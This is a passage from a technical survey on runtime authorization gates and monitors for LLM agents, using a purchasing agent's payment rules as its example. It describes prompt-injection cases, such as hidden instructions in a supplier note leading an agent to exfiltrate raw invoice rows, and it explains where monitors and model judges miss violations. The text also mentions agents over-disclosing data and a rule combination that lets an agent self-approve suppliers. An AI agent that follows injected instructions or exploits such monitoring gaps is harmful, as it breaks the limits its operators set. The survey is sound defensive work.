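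These rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the teams used different models and attacks. Results vary even for CaMeL, an earlier defense that tracks the origin of every value and was included in both the ActGov and ToolFence tests. CaMeL completed between 18% and 31% of the attack-free AgentDojo tasks in the ActGov tests, depending on the model, and 43% with Qwen3-max in the ToolFence tests.

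**ActGov** turns the user's request into a list of the tools and resources the task needs and blocks every call outside it. Calls within the list must also pass two sets of rules. One set applies to every task and includes a ban on outgoing messages prompted by injected text. The other requires an extra step in doubtful cases, such as the user's approval when the source of an argument is unclear. The rules test short records of the situation. Ordinary code fills in the records it can read from the system, such as whether an approval is outstanding, and a language model fills in others, such as whether an argument came from untrusted text, by choosing from a fixed list of values. The final decision is deterministic, but it can still be wrong if the model chose the wrong value.

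A language model also drafts the rules before deployment from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and failed defenses, and people review them. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which agents must follow some legitimate third-party instructions, ActGov kept the attack success rate at or below 0.7% with all four models. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, the agent completed 60.0% of the attack-free tasks under ActGov, compared with 76.7% when undefended.

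The most important result for deployment is that the agent completed few attack-free tasks when Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on one benchmark to another. With the AgentDojo rules, no attack succeeded on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10.0% of the attack-free tasks. With the AgentDyn rules, it completed 22.4% of those on AgentDojo. A company whose purchasing agent starts handling travel bookings should therefore expect many false blocks until someone extends the rules. The main results may also be somewhat too favorable, because the team split each benchmark by task-attack pair, so the same user task could appear in both the development and test halves.

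**AgentCap** grants authority for one narrow purpose at a time. When the agent proposes a call, the policy engine checks seven conditions and, if all hold, issues a signed token tied to the agent, session, action, resource and stated purpose. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must first hold a token for checking the balance. The agent supplies the stated purpose, so checking it offers little protection if the agent has been manipulated. The check on arguments is more useful because the policy marks the payee as sensitive, and the engine rejects a payee that appears only in untrusted text but accepts one the user also named.

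AgentCap also tracks each agent's conduct with a mutable attribute, a trust score that starts at 0.8. Every anomaly, including a denied request, multiplies the score by 0.7. After two anomalies the score is 0.392 and the agent loses its right to make changes. After three it is 0.274, and the engine revokes all the agent's tokens and isolates the agent. The denied 800-euro payment in the purchasing example would count as an anomaly, so an agent could lose its authority just by repeatedly hitting its daily limit.

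An agent can delegate a token to a sub-agent only if the action and resource stay the same, the number of calls and the lifetime do not increase, and the permitted depth of further delegation decreases. This could enforce R7 if the company made each invoice a separate resource, because a sub-agent would then hold tokens only for its own invoices. A token for the whole payment account would not be enough. Because the stated condition compares each delegated token only with the token it came from, it would not by itself stop an agent with five calls left from giving five to each of two sub-agents.

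Suresh and Gao wrote their policies by hand from the tool descriptions and user tasks, and froze them before testing. With the older model GPT-4o, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 45.6% to 5.1%. On InjecAgent, a second benchmark of hidden instructions, it fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4, while task success without attacks dropped by 11.7 and 5.9 points. Each figure comes from a single run. The remaining attacks either targeted the agent's messages to the user, which no check on tool calls can catch, or used arguments and data fields that the policy had not marked.

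**ToolFence** keeps its records in a Petri net, in which tokens sit in "places" and a step can occur only when the right tokens are available. The net has places for the stage of the task, for capabilities and for evidence, which here means data that tools have returned. For a proposed call c and a matching capability γ, the test is:

stage fits γ ∧ tool and effect match γ ∧ arguments match γ ∧ uses left in γ > 0

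Evidence can supply a value that a capability requires, but it can never create a capability. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, the payee must come from that bill. A payment to an account number from some other message is not authorized, even if the tool and the amount are the same.

This design also handles two problems that the UCON formulas left unsolved. ToolFence tests a call and reserves one use in a single atomic step, so two sub-agents cannot both take the last use. It then marks the use as consumed if the tool confirms that the action happened, releases it if the tool confirms that it did not, and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unknown. The budget counts uses, not euros, so R2 would need the same procedure applied to a sum of money.

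Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model translates the user's request into capabilities. The model sometimes omits a necessary one, so a second, isolated model can review the missing capability and add it to the net. Li and colleagues tested the system with parts removed in turn, using Llama3.3-70B on the Agent Security Bench benchmark. Without the checks on arguments, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without capabilities added later, task completion under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% the agent achieved with no defense.

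Another of their tests used 285 unauthorized proposals. A check on the tool alone admitted about 89% of them. That share fell to 81% when the source of the arguments was also checked, to 41% when the stage of the task was added, and to under 2% when the number of uses was added. The researchers had added the proposals made at the wrong stage or repeated after the permitted use, so the size of the last two drops depends on how many they included. But the test confirms that checks without a record of the task let such calls through. All five proposals that passed every check came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a supposed new landlord. Checking the source of the arguments cannot help there, because the account did come from the user.

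ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that spread misleading material over many records. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%, the lowest rate of any defense tested. Scattered instructions can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may then approve it. In a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, mostly because of the extra calls to language models. AgentCap's own checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds each.

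### Enforcement in the operating system

Engines placed in front of the tools cover only the actions that the agent declares, which is the gap *Kairos* pointed out. ActPlane instead watches the operating system, which a script, like any other process, has to use to start programs, open files and make network connections.

ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and connections, and passes them on whenever one affects another. A process that reads a file of passwords gets the file's label, and so does any program it starts. If one of them later tries to connect to an outside server, a rule can block the connection. ActPlane keeps labels for the whole session, along with a record of the order of events. To enforce "run the tests before committing", it checks that a test run has succeeded since the last change to the code. A rule can block an operation before it happens, kill the process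 responsible, or only notify the agent. Only blocking prevents the operation, because the kill option acts after it has occurred.

Agents can write rules for themselves and their sub-agents, since they often know which command or folder a vague instruction refers to. A sub-agent inherits its parent's rules and can add to them, but cannot remove or weaken any. Rules that a trusted party loads before the agent starts therefore still apply even if an attacker takes control of the agent.

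Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with other defenses on 190 recorded runs, covering 38 rules from real projects. A language model judged the outcome correct in 75.8% of the runs with ActPlane. Three defenses that work on tool calls scored between 45% and 49%. One of them used pattern matching like that in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The three tool-call defenses did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost nothing when the forbidden action was hidden in another file. ActPlane's explanations to the agent mattered almost as much as its position. When it blocked actions without giving a reason, its score dropped to 53.7%, because the agent usually failed to correct itself.

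In the OpenAgentSafety test, which uses workplace tasks that invite unsafe actions, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it, so false blocks are a real drawback. ActPlane added little running time: 1.9% for a replay of an agent's work with 32 rules loaded, and up to 8.4% for a heavy software build with 100 rules. No rule was triggered in these timing tests.

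ActPlane could not replace the purchasing agent's payment gate, because the operating system can detect a connection to the bank but cannot read the payee and amount inside the encrypted message. For the same general reason, ActPlane missed some unsafe changes made inside a remote service. A company whose agent both makes payments and runs scripts would need a gate at the payment service for R1 and R2, and something like ActPlane for the scripts.

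### What services and draft standards offer

Commercial products have so far concentrated on deciding individual requests. AWS AgentCore Policy, an Amazon cloud service, checks each of an agent's interactions at a gateway. Shajari reports that it applies deterministic policies written in Cedar, a language for access rules, or in another language, Dogwood. Such a policy can express R1 directly, but R2 requires another component to maintain the daily total and supply it with each request.

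The Model Context Protocol's authorization specification covers less. It uses OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account, to control which agents may connect to a protected server over the web. Suresh and Gao point out that its November 2025 revision does not standardize checks on a call's purpose, the origin of its arguments, the steps that must come before it, or dangerous combinations of permissions. An agent with a valid token for the payment server passes the protocol's check, but the company must decide separately whether the agent may pay a particular supplier.

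AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines how an enforcement point sends a request to a decision point and receives the answer. This would let the company replace one policy engine with another, but the standard does not determine how often the enforcement point sends requests.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) gives services a common format for reporting security events to each other, so that a service can reduce someone's access after they have logged in. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, a draft on agent authentication and authorization covers identity, delegation and reducing an agent's privileges while it works. Another draft, known as AIMS, describes signals that report a relevant change and lead to reduced access or a new policy decision.

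The Agent Action Decision Protocol comes closest to what R2 and R3 require. It separates an agent's general capability from permission for one action with particular arguments, and its decisions can depend on budgets, reservations, approvals and kill switches. But Shajari notes that the protocol is an individual's draft, not an IETF standard.

### Per-request checks and ongoing control

Many of these systems could be called continuous because they make decisions throughout a task. UCON's stricter definition would also require them to stop an hour-long script already running when the manager revokes the task.

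A gateway that evaluates only new requests does not recheck a call that is already running. ActGov and ToolFence add a record of earlier calls, which improves the next decision but still leaves running calls unchecked. AgentCap can revoke tokens it has already issued, and its gateway will then refuse them, but it describes no way to interrupt a call that the gateway has already forwarded. In ACCA, a change in the evidence can reduce the agent's authority even when no request is pending, and the reduction takes effect when an action reaches an enforcement point.

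For ongoing control, CAEP and the AIMS draft supply the message that something has changed, but the receiving service still has to find and stop the affected sessions. ActPlane can act on a running process, and in one test a new rule reached the kernel in about 26 microseconds. The rule applies only when the process next does something ActPlane monitors, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. A script that was only calculating would continue, though it could not send its results anywhere the rule blocked.

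## Which rules can be enforced while an agent acts

A gate has to decide on each tool call using only what has happened so far. That is enough to enforce some of the purchasing agent's seven rules but not others, however well engineers build the gate. In 2000, computer scientists began to work out which rules a monitor can enforce on an ordinary program as it runs, and most of their results carry over to agents.

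### Stopping a program and holding back its actions

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break the policy. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Such a monitor has information about only the current run. It cannot rely on anything the program might do later, and it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider concludes that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations always occur at a definite point in a single run.

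One of Schneider's example policies bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It moves to the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops the program if the program tries to send a message. R3 has the same form, with the manager's revocation in place of the file read.

If R1, R2 and R3 each have a monitor of this kind, the monitors together enforce all three rules. A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule than the company needs, which guarantees the original rule but stops some runs that comply with it. In the extreme case, the stricter rule forbids everything.

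*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes a more powerful monitor, the "edit automaton", which can suppress a single action without ending the program and can insert actions of its own. The paper also sets two requirements for any monitor. It must be sound, meaning that whatever gets past it obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it does not change the meaning of a run that already obeys the rule. In the terms used so far, a sound monitor has no misses and a transparent one has no false blocks.

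Ligatti and colleagues' main example is a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them, before or after. When a customer takes apples first, a monitor that can only stop the program has no good option. If it permits the action, the customer may never pay, and if it stops the program, it may have stopped a customer who would have paid. An edit automaton can hold back the taking of the apples and release it together with the payment. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, for runs that eventually end, an edit automaton can enforce any computable rule about single runs by holding back all actions until the sequence so far complies, then releasing them.

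*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. Edit automata can still enforce more than safety properties on these programs, but not every rule. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before closing the previous one. It closes every file eventually, but after the first step it always has a file open. An automaton that held back the program's actions until all files were closed would therefore hold them back forever. An agent that always made its next payment before reporting the previous one would cause the same problem under R4, which requires a notice to the finance office after every payment.

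Holding an action back is even harder when it has to reach the outside world. To hold back a payment until the notice arrives, the gate would have to report to the agent that the payment had gone through when it had not. If the notice must quote the bank's reference number, the agent could never write it. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same difficulty with email, where a monitor can't simulate sending a message, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it.

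The 2003 report showed that even an edit automaton enforces only safety properties if it must release each action of a compliant run before considering the next, and the program may attempt actions in any order. Ligatti and colleagues expected these conditions to be usual for interactive programs, which need the result of one action to continue. An agent that reads each tool's output before choosing its next call is such a program.

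### The limit for gates in front of irreversible actions

Ray proves a similar limit for gates directly, using strict versions of the two requirements. A gate is sound if the committed effects never break the rule, whatever calls an agent proposes. It is transparent if, whenever the proposed calls comply, it commits exactly those calls at every step, without blocking, delaying or altering any of them.

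The gate also needs a memory. In Ray's model this consists of a fixed set of states, a fixed number of registers for data such as a supplier's name, and counters, including a separate counter for each recipient if the rule requires one. A history is permitted if the effects committed so far have not yet broken the rule beyond repair. Ray's first theorem covers every rule that at least one run satisfies:

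a gate can enforce the rule soundly and transparently ⇔ the rule is a safety property, and the gate's memory can recognize its permitted histories

R2 meets both conditions. Its memory needs a counter for the day's total, and a trusted clock has to supply the date.

The right-to-left proof of the theorem constructs the gate. The gate keeps track of the history, allows a proposed call if the history would still be permitted with that call added, and blocks it otherwise. The gate is sound because a run can break a safety property only by leaving the permitted histories, which the gate prevents. It is transparent because a compliant run never leaves them, so the gate never blocks its calls.

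For the other direction, suppose that a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some run breaks the rule even though the agent could still have complied after every step. At each step of this run, the history, the next call and the facts the gate can test are the same as in some compliant run. Transparency requires the gate to allow the call in the compliant run, and because the gate decides from these inputs alone, it must also allow the call in the bad run. This holds at every step, so the gate allows the entire bad run and is not sound.

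The condition on memory holds because a gate that enforces the rule already contains a recognizer for the permitted histories. A history is permitted exactly when the gate runs on it without blocking or changing any action.

R4 is outside the limit. A run in which the agent pays an invoice and never sends the notice breaks R4, but at no particular moment, because the agent could always still send the notice. The gate, however, must allow or block the payment when the agent proposes it. Blocking it may stop an agent that would have sent the notice, while allowing it lets the money go out with no guarantee that the notice will follow.

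Ray shows that, for any gate a computer can run, an enforceable rule must be a safety property, and some algorithm must be able to recognize its permitted histories. This holds even if the gate makes random decisions, replaces one action with another, or uses a different kind of memory.

The theorem's assumptions may not hold for a deployed gate. The theorem assumes that the facts the gate tests are correct, but a language model that judges whether a text is confidential will sometimes be wrong. It also does not account for how a block affects what the agent does next. Finally, the company cannot use the theorem to predict what its policy will permit.

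### What a deadline or a stricter rule can recover

An obvious way to fix R4 is to add a deadline, such as "the notice must follow within an hour". Schneider did the same with rules about availability. "Nobody is denied the resource forever" becomes a safety property when "forever" is replaced with "for longer than a fixed maximum time", because a violation then happens at a definite moment.

Some safety properties still cannot be enforced. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. One of its sample policies requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If the delivery doesn't happen in time, the event that breaks the policy is a clock tick, which no monitor can prevent. The one-hour version of R4 is unenforceable for the same reason, since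 a gate can detect that the notice is late but cannot make it arrive.

Another of their policies forbids logging in for three time units after a failed login. A monitor controls neither the clock nor the failure, but it can enforce this policy because only a login can break it, and the monitor can block logins. R3 can be enforced for the same reason. The gate doesn't control when the manager revokes the task, but only a later action by the agent can break the rule.

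To make R4 enforceable, the company has to rewrite it as a rule that only a payment can break, such as "No second payment before the notice for the first." The gate records whether a notice is outstanding and blocks payments while it is. At most one payment can then go unreported, which may be good enough, but that payment could be the largest of the day. The rule also creates false blocks. An agent that pays twelve invoices and then sends twelve notices complies with R4, but the gate would stop it at the second invoice.

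A looser version blocks payments only while any notice is more than an hour late. The agent could then work through its invoices in batches, but it could also spend the full 5,000 euros that R2 allows within an hour and report none of it.

The company could also have the payment service send the notice automatically with each payment. The notice would then no longer depend on what the agent does later, but the finance office would receive a standard message without the agent's reasons for paying. Where this is possible, it seems better than either of the stricter rules.

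### Steps that are each allowed but together break a rule

Some violations happen at a definite moment but can't be detected by checking only the call that causes them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices and may send the outside auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and the request is forbidden only because of how the agent made the file several steps earlier. The paper calls this a cumulative authorization failure.

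Ray's theorem implies that a gate can enforce such a rule if it stores enough history, because the violation occurs when the agent sends the file out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps a graph of which files the agent derived from which, where it copied them, and who received access. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor links it to everything the agent read to produce it. The monitor also has to evaluate how the agent derived the file, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows. It returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown. When used as a gate, it blocks both violations and unknowns.

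The test of the gate used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and 24 attack scenarios that had not been used in development. Sixteen of these scenarios depended on earlier steps. With the gate, the number of malicious runs in which the agent carried out forbidden actions fell from 52 to 6 of 120 for Llama and from 58 to 7 of 120 for Qwen. The agents also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks, with Llama dropping from 104 to 100 of 120 and Qwen from 110 to 106.

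A separate test with scripted cases measured how much the monitor's memory contributed. The full monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, or 86%. Without the links between files it caught 60%, and without any record of earlier steps only 20%. When it had only general warnings about sensitive actions instead of the user's own restriction, it caught 37.5% and raised more false alerts. When part of the event record was missing, detection fell to 64%, and the gate blocked so many unknown cases that the agents completed only 77% of the harmless tasks. A company that cannot record everything its agent reads and writes should probably expect results closer to these.

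Many companies would rather have a person approve such actions. In the same paper, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about requests from an agent, half of them malicious. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
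| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen was Hossain and colleagues' own design. After adjustment, the rate of malicious approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with it than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so it may not have helped. Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the malicious requests. Reviewers at work might do worse, because real attacks are rare and people get used to clicking "approve".

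*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure without any attack. Qwen3-30B performed a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but the user had consented to only a limited amount in total. The agent disclosed too much in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose made almost no difference, leaving 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total of disclosures eliminated the violations and blocked nothing in 120 control runs. R2 uses the same remedy for money. A second model, Gemma-4, never broke the rule, with or without a guard.

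### Rules that only a comparison of runs can test

R6 requires that confidential bids have no influence on who receives an invitation to the next tender. Suppose the agent has to choose three of four approved suppliers, and consider two possible runs:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invite three suppliers | Invite three suppliers |
| Approved suppliers | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm |
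| Cedar's confidential bid in the last tender | 80,000 euros | 120,000 euros |
| Suppliers invited | Alder, Birch, Cedar | Alder, Birch, Elm |

Either list of invitations would be fine by itself, and no step in either run is forbidden. But apart from the invitations, the runs differ only in Cedar's bid, so unless the agent chooses at random, the bid must have influenced its choice.

R6 is therefore a hyperproperty, a rule about a set of runs whose violation may show only when someone compares them. Schneider had already observed that rules about the flow of information are of this kind, because whether a secret influences an output depends on what the output would have been with a different secret. Pandey and colleagues apply the idea to the purpose for which an agent may use information. A set S of runs satisfies their rule if, for every two runs t and t′ in S:

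low(t) = low(t′) ∧ D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the ordinary input, such as the task and the supplier register, and hi(t) is the sensitive information, such as the bids. D picks out the part of the sensitive information that the agent may use. For R6, D might include whether a supplier submitted its last bid on time but not the amount of that bid. obs(t) is everything the agent discloses, and α picks out the part that matters to the policy, which here is the list of invited suppliers but not the wording of the emails. The agent must therefore invite the same suppliers in any two runs where everything it may use is the same.

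Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor of single runs can detect violations of this rule without false alarms. A set that contains only one run always satisfies the rule, because the run can be compared only with itself and its output is the same. A monitor of single runs checks each run without comparing it to others, so if it flags a run, it would also flag that run when it is the only one in the set, which is a false alarm. A monitor that never raises a false alarm can therefore never flag any run, and it misses every violation. A better model or more detailed records of the run would not change this.

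The result depends on a strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose the agent wrote in its notes that it was dropping Cedar because of the high bid. Most companies would want to stop that run, but under this definition stopping it is a false alarm, because a single run can't violate the rule. A monitor that reads the agent's notes might catch some real violations, but it would also flag agents that wrote such a note and would have made the same choice anyway. It would miss any agent that left the reason out.

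Most language models also choose partly at random, so two runs can differ without any leak. A more suitable rule for them is that the bids must not change the probabilities of the agent's choices. Pandey and colleagues show that a single run can't establish whether an agent follows this rule either, because any list it produces could have come from an honest agent or a leaking one.

### Guardrails, judges and one audited agent

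Pandey and colleagues assessed existing defenses by sorting monitors into levels, with each level adding something the monitor can observe. They then asked how many of eight classes of failure each level can detect. The classes range from ignoring the user's intent to misusing delegated authority, and R6 belongs to the class they call relational purpose.

The ladder includes six guardrails. The simplest requires a person to approve each tool call. Task Shield compares each action with the user's task, and CaMeL tracks where values come from. RTBAS, Fides and SAFEFLOW label information and track where it goes.

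| Step | What the monitor can now observe | Guardrails placed here | Classes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | The current action | Per-tool approval | 0 of 8 |
| P1 | The user's approximate intent | Task Shield | 1 |
| P2 | Labels for information flow and purpose | | 2 |
| P3 | Where data came from | RTBAS | 3 |
| P4 | Consent for each action | | 4 |
| P5 | Delegated authority | CaMeL | 5 |
| P5+ | Running totals of what the agent has done and disclosed | | 6 |
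| P6 | Transfers between domains | Fides, SAFEFLOW | 7 |
| P7 | Other runs of the same agent | None | 8 |

Pandey and colleagues rated the six from their published designs, without running any of them. They gave each one the highest step it could plausibly reach, so a real implementation might catch less. P6 also covers one of the seven classes only with some false alarms. The numbers in the middle of the table depend on how they divided failures into classes. The result for the last class is firmer, because the proof applies to every monitor that looks at one run at a time.

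Another experiment tested whether language models could do better as judges. It used a scheduling task in which an assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. A solver-based tool found the shortest pair of runs that broke this rule. The assistant offers slot 10 when the hidden reason is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged such runs one action at a time, each in 30 trials (ten scenarios repeated three times).

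Eight of the nine judges never blocked anything in these runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 trials, but it also blocked one in 30 trials with harmless runs. All nine blocked an openly malicious action every time, so leniency alone doesn't explain these results. When Pandey and colleagues showed them both runs together, eight judges flagged the violation in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. All of these pairs broke the rule, so the trials don't measure how often the judges would wrongly flag a harmless pair.

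Agents do not necessarily break such rules often. Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 by comparing its runs offline and found none of the failures they tested for. The model refused to forward output to a stranger in all 10 trials with injected instructions, and it stayed within the user's consent in another 10. In 80 scheduling trials, the hidden reason had no detectable influence on the slots it offered. Because the samples were small, the true failure rates could be as high as 26% for the first two tests and 3.7% for the third, at 95% confidence.

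The scheduling audit nearly gave the opposite result. A first analysis found a significant leak, which held up across repetitions. When the researchers read the raw outputs, they saw that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that appeared more often in one of them, a difference in phrasing that did not matter to the policy. A company that compares runs for R6 could easily make the same mistake.

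### Comparing runs, accepting false alarms or hiding the bids

To detect violations of R6, a company could run the agent again in a test environment with different bids before the invitations go out, and see whether the list changes. This at least doubles the work of choosing suppliers. Because agents choose partly at random, one difference proves little, and Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of runs can answer the question with certainty for every possible agent. The company could instead audit samples of runs afterwards, which is easier to organize but would not undo invitations already sent.

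The other way to detect violations is to accept false alarms. Schneider noted that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule that is sufficient to prevent it. For R6, the stricter rule could be that an agent that has opened any bid may not send invitations for the rest of the task. This has the same form as Schneider's rule about files and messages, and a gate can enforce it with two states. It also blocks every agent that read the bids for a legitimate reason and would have ignored them when choosing suppliers. If preparing a tender requires reading old bids, the rule prevents the agent from doing that job.

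Prevention avoids the dilemma by limiting what the agent can read, so no monitor has to find the violation afterwards. Pandey and colleagues suggest generating each disclosure only from the information that the purpose allows. The company could let a separate sub-agent with no access to the bids choose the suppliers, which takes only an ordinary entry in the access matrix. The sub-agent's instructions must also come from someone who has not used the bids. If the main agent reads the bids and then tells the sub-agent to leave out Cedar, the separation achieves nothing. This approach requires an extra run and loses anything useful the bids could have contributed, but R6 forbids using them for this choice anyway. It looks like the best available option for the purchasing agent.

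The following shows which of the seven rules can be enforced, assuming that every relevant call passes through the gate and that the facts the gate uses are current and correct.

| Rule | Kind of rule | What the gate needs | What the gate can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: approved suppliers only | Safety property | The current supplier register | Enforce it |
| R2: at most 5,000 euros a day | Safety property | A running total, updated atomically, and a trusted clock | Enforce it |
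| R3: nothing after revocation | Safety property | The current status of the task | Enforce it for every new call |
| R4: a notice eventually follows each payment | Not a safety property | A record of outstanding notices | Enforce only a stricter substitute, with some false blocks |
| R5: no confidential content to outsiders | Safety property, given a correct judgment of what a text reveals | A record of what the agent derived from what, and a judgment of the content | Enforce it as reliably as the content is judged |
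| R6: invitations independent of confidential bids | Hyperproperty | Other runs to compare, or a sub-agent without access to the bids | Enforce only a stricter substitute, such as no invitations after reading a bid |
| R7: sub-agents pay only assigned invoices | Safety property | A record of who started each sub-agent and which invoices it received | Enforce it |

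## Whether a policy's consequences can be computed in advance

A gate can enforce every rule it has and still let the purchasing agent do something the company never intended, because permitted actions change the facts that later decisions depend on. Suppose the company adds three rules to save time. The agent may enter a new supplier in the register with the status "trial". It may pay a trial supplier up to 100 euros per invoice. After three such payments, the system changes the supplier's status to "approved". Each rule looks reasonable, but together they let the agent get any supplier approved by entering it in the register and making three small payments. The agent can then pay that supplier up to the daily limit.

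Before deploying the agent, the company would like a program that either finds such a sequence or proves that none exists. Whether anyone can write that program depends on what the policy language can express.

### One request and every possible sequence

Deciding a single request takes little computation. Zhang, Sandhu and Parisi-Presicce (2006), in *Safety Analysis of Usage Control Authorization Models*, calculated the amount for a simplified version of UCON. The decision point tries every policy on the current attributes of the subject and the object, so the work grows at most in proportion to the number of policies times the number of tests. For 50 policies that draw on 200 tests, that is at most 10,000 evaluations, most of them simple comparisons.

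The safety problem, which despite its name is not about safety properties, concerns every sequence of requests that a policy allows. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, write the requirement as:

□¬hasRight(s, o, r)

Subject s must not have right r over object o now or in any state that the policy allows the system to reach. In the example, s is the agent, r is "pay" and o is an invoice from a supplier that the purchasing department never reviewed.

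Because the question covers every sequence of requests, a "safe" answer holds for any agent, however capable, as long as the agent can change the system only through the requests in the analysis. An "unsafe" answer means that a harmful sequence exists, but a particular agent might never find it or want to use it.

The analyst also has to decide whom to trust. Li and Tripunitara leave out changes that trusted subjects initiate, because an administrator can usually grant anything and almost any system would otherwise count as unsafe. Trusted subjects must stay in the model, though, since others may use them as intermediaries. If the company treats its manager as trusted, the analysis won't cover an agent that persuades the manager to approve a supplier.

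### The access matrix and the Turing machine

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman posed the safety problem in 1976 for an access matrix that users can change through commands. They proved it undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every policy of this kind. They also found restricted cases that an algorithm can decide. In one, each command makes only a single change, such as entering one right or creating one object. This restriction is severe because a command that creates an object cannot also record any relationship between the object and its creator, as Rajkumar and Sandhu point out in *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Identifier Attribute Domains*. A company could not use such commands to record which agent started which sub-agent.

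Zhang and colleagues took up the question for UCON. They considered only authorizations checked before use, and treated each use as one indivisible step. In their notation, a policy has a condition, a permission and a list of updates:

p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → permit(s, o, r); update₁; …; updateₖ

One example policy lets anonymous users read a document a combined total of ten times. The condition is that the document has reads left, and the update subtracts one for each read.

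They proved the safety problem undecidable for this model by using policies to build a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape is an object whose attributes record the symbol in the cell, the machine's state if the head is there, the identity of a linked cell, and whether the cell is the last one in use. Each policy performs one kind of step, and when the head moves past the last cell, a policy creates a new object. One permission becomes available only if the machine reaches its accepting state. An algorithm for the safety problem could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine ever accepts, which no algorithm can do.

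The proof uses attributes with unlimited values and the creation of unlimited objects. Later research varied these two features:

| Values an attribute can take | Creation of new objects | Safety problem before use |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, such as text of any length | None | Undecidable |
| A finite set | None | Decidable |
| A finite set | Limited | Decidable |
| A finite set | Unlimited | Decidable, but at least PSPACE-hard |
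| Identifiers that requests can set only once | Unlimited | Published as decidable, but the proof appears to fail |
| The same identifiers plus one attribute with a finite set of values | Unlimited | Undecidable |

### Finite attributes and the size of the search

If every attribute has a finite set of values and no request creates an object, the system has a finite number of states. Zhang and colleagues represent these states as a graph, with an arrow from one state to another if a request can change the first into the second. The safety problem is then to search for a path from the starting state to one that allows the permission. The search always ends, and it takes time polynomial in the number of states.

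Computing a policy's consequences is difficult because there can be so many states. Ten objects with three attributes each have 30 attributes in total. If each attribute can be null (no value) or have one of four values, there are 5³⁰ possible states, or about 9.3 × 10²⁰. A computer that examined a billion states a second would need about 30,000 years to examine them all, and an eleventh object would multiply the number of states by 125. This is a worst case, because most policies can reach only some of these states and good tools examine many states together. But even when the question is decidable, a company can't assume that a program will answer it before the agent goes live.

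R2 counts as finite because its total is counted in cents and can never exceed 5,000 euros, which leaves 500,001 possible values. Zhang and colleagues model only changes that result from access, not outside events such as a customer topping up an account, so the company would have to add R2's midnight reset to the model as a separate step.

Zhang and colleagues also allowed some creation of new objects, under three conditions. Every creation must change the attributes of both the creator and the new object. No chain of creations may lead back to an earlier combination of attribute values. No series of updates may return a creator to a combination from which it could create something. These conditions limit the number of generations and the number of children in each.

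The paper's example is a music CD with a license for ten copies. Each copy reduces the number left by one, and the copies come without a license, so nobody can copy them again. A company could similarly limit sub-agents by letting the main agent start only a fixed number of them and not letting sub-agents start any. But the theorem's conditions are strict. If the main agent also has an attribute that switches between "busy" and "idle", it can return to an earlier combination of attribute values, and the theorem no longer applies, even though the number of sub-agents is still limited.

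### Unlimited creation with finite attributes

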